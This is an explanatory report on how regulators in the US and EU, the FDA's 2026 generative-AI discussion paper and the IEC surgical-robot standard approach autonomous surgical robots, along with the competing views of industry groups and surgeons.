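The FDA's August discussion paper (2026) covers medical devices that use generative AI, meaning software that produces new content such as text or images. The agency asked for comments by 19 October. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything.

Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the discussion paper suggests grading a device on two scales. The first runs from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and the second from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. The surgical examples below are illustrative and don't come from the FDA.

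| | Limited consequences | Severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | An estimate of when the operation will end | A display of where the bile duct runs |
| Acts while a clinician watches | A robot that harvests hair follicles | A robot that clips and cuts the duct |
| Acts alone | A robot that clears away bottles after surgery | A robot that stops internal bleeding with no clinician present |

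Using two scales avoids equating autonomy with risk, which the IEC's technical report also warns against. A display never touches the patient, but a surgeon who trusts an incorrect one can cut a duct. The scales don't specify how to combine the two grades, so someone still has to decide whether the duct display needs more evidence than the hair robot.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper's examples of fully autonomous action include prescribing medication and starting a set of clinical orders, so the paper does not obviously cover surgical robots. But a learned controller like SRT-H shares some of the features that concern the FDA. It can respond differently to similar inputs, and nobody can test every image it might receive. It is unclear whether the FDA would count such a controller as generative AI.

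The paper also suggests evaluating devices somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors, who don't have to face every possible case before they qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge, safety and ability to handle new cases. The manufacturer would then confirm the device's performance under real or realistic conditions. The evidence could range from old patient records to a randomised trial.

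One option in between is shadow deployment, in which the software runs during real care without affecting it. A surgical robot, for example, could record where it would have cut while a surgeon operates. Developers could compare thousands of its choices with those of surgeons at no risk to patients. However, the surgeon would be making all the movements, so the test would not cover how the robot handles tissue that it has pulled or torn itself, and a controller that did well could still fail once it was moving the instruments.

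Examiners can test a surgeon on a sample of cases because they have long experience of how human skill carries over from one case to another. They have no such experience with learned controllers, which also weakens the comparison with doctors. A surgeon who can find the duct in clear tissue will usually notice when blood has hidden it, but software may label the blood as tissue with high confidence.

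The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale, in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This may be reasonable for software whose mistakes a doctor can correct, but it is harder to justify for a robot that cuts, because monitoring detects an injury only after it happens. Current incident reports would also be a poor basis for this monitoring, since they can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

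Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA expects to keep its existing risk-based approach and aims to issue formal guidance. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) predicts that the approach modelled on doctors would require dramatic changes in how the agency reviews devices, and almost certainly new legislation. Both may be right, because the FDA could adopt the two scales under current law and leave the rest to Congress.

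### The international safety standard

Chinzei's group wrote IEC 80601-2-77, a safety standard published in 2019. It adds requirements for surgical robots to IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment. Its title uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment" instead of "robot", much as the FDA avoided the word in 2015.

The standard covers basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety means freedom from unacceptable risk caused directly by physical hazards, such as electric shock or a moving arm that crushes someone's hand. Essential performance means any clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk, which could include keeping an instrument still when a robot holds it beside an artery.

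The standard also covers the connections between the robot, its instruments and other equipment. These connections matter because surgeons often attach tools that cut with electric current, and the current must not reach the patient by an unintended path.

The standard leaves much of the detail to manufacturers' own risk management. This suits a standard that has to cover both hip and abdominal robots, but it also leaves the hardest questions about autonomy to each manufacturer. The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for recognising a bile duct or specify how many unusual cases a learned controller has to handle, so a robot could meet every electrical and mechanical requirement and still cut the wrong structure.

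### European rules

Medical robots sold in the European Union must meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence before the device goes on sale. A manufacturer can use clinical data from an older device only if its technical, biological and clinical characteristics closely match those of the new one. A manufacturer would have trouble meeting that condition if it used data from a teleoperated robot to support an autonomous one.

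One of the regulation's classification rules could put some autonomous robots in the highest class. The rule covers devices that treat a patient and contain a diagnostic function that largely determines how they manage that patient. The regulation's examples are closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators. A robot that identified a tumour and then decided where to cut might qualify, although its manufacturer could argue that the surgeon made the diagnosis and the robot only located the tissue.

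The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one's safety functions, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. The Act's requirements include that people can oversee such a system, remain aware of automation bias and stop the system in a safe state. Stopping safely is complicated for a surgical robot because the safe state depends on what the instrument is holding. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

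The organisers of a robotics workshop drew two conclusions from such rules in the University of Verona's *Workshop at ICRA 2024* (2024). Autonomous surgical robots should not operate unattended, so they need to keep the surgeon's controls and displays. The robot's autonomous and teleoperated parts also have to exchange information, because otherwise a surgeon who took over would find the instruments in positions that the console didn't reflect.

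### Are the existing rules enough?

Industry groups mostly want to keep the present system. AdvaMed (2026), which represents US device makers, asked the government in February to uphold the FDA's risk-based approach and adapt it where new technology requires. It also wants the agency to recognise international standards promptly. Companies and industry groups recommend that the FDA monitor AI through the quality-management rules manufacturers already follow rather than create a new framework, according to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

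In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales in principle but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay useful products and discourage investment.

Surgeons and researchers are more likely to call for a new approach. SAGES (2025), a US society of keyhole surgeons, argues that regulators designed the device classes for products with fixed functions, and that the classes are poorly suited to machines that combine hardware and AI. The society warns that autonomous systems could make life-threatening errors. It also welcomes FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans, under which the agency agrees in advance to specified software updates. Such a plan could let a company retrain its controller on new operations without applying again each time.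 The plan's tests would need to detect an update that improved average performance but made the system worse at recognising arteries.

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, written by surgeons and engineers, calls for new regulatory frameworks, trial methods, reporting standards and training. It predicts that robots will become autonomous but that surgeons will still supervise them and make the major decisions. It also warns that AI decisions could cause confusion about who is in charge. This would be a safety problem as well as a legal one, because two people might each wait for the other to press the stop button.

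These positions reflect interests as well as expertise. Manufacturers save time and money if the FDA lets them use familiar regulatory routes, and surgeons have a professional stake in remaining in charge. None of the documents compares injury rates under different regulatory systems.

Opinion surveys are even less useful for measuring risk. Röttger and colleagues' survey of surgeons covered only navigation systems. A survey about autonomous robots could show whether surgeons would accept them, which is relevant to Agler's point about rejection, but it wouldn't show whether the robots are safe, because surgeons could like a dangerous one.

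SAGES and AdvaMed disagree less than they seem to. The FDA can already require clinical trials through premarket approval, so it doesn't need a new law to be strict with a robot that cuts by itself. But manufacturers and reviewers lack an agreed set of tests for such a robot. SAGES has a good case that the present categories weren't designed for these robots. AdvaMed also has a good case that guidance and standards can fill much of the gap, although neither has done so yet.

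Comments on the FDA's draft robot guidance show that much remains unsettled even for surgeon-controlled machines. AdvaMed asked the FDA in November to make the draft more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want lighter cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers to questions about animal testing and simulation.

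Those answers would matter even more for autonomous robots. A learned controller needs tests on far more variations of anatomy than researchers could reproduce in live animals, so its developers will want simulated operations to count as evidence. Since success in simulation is a poor guide to how a real robot will perform, the FDA could require the manufacturer to show on real tissue that the simulator predicts the important failures. Less prescriptive guidance would let companies choose suitable tests for each robot, but it would also make it harder to compare results between robots.
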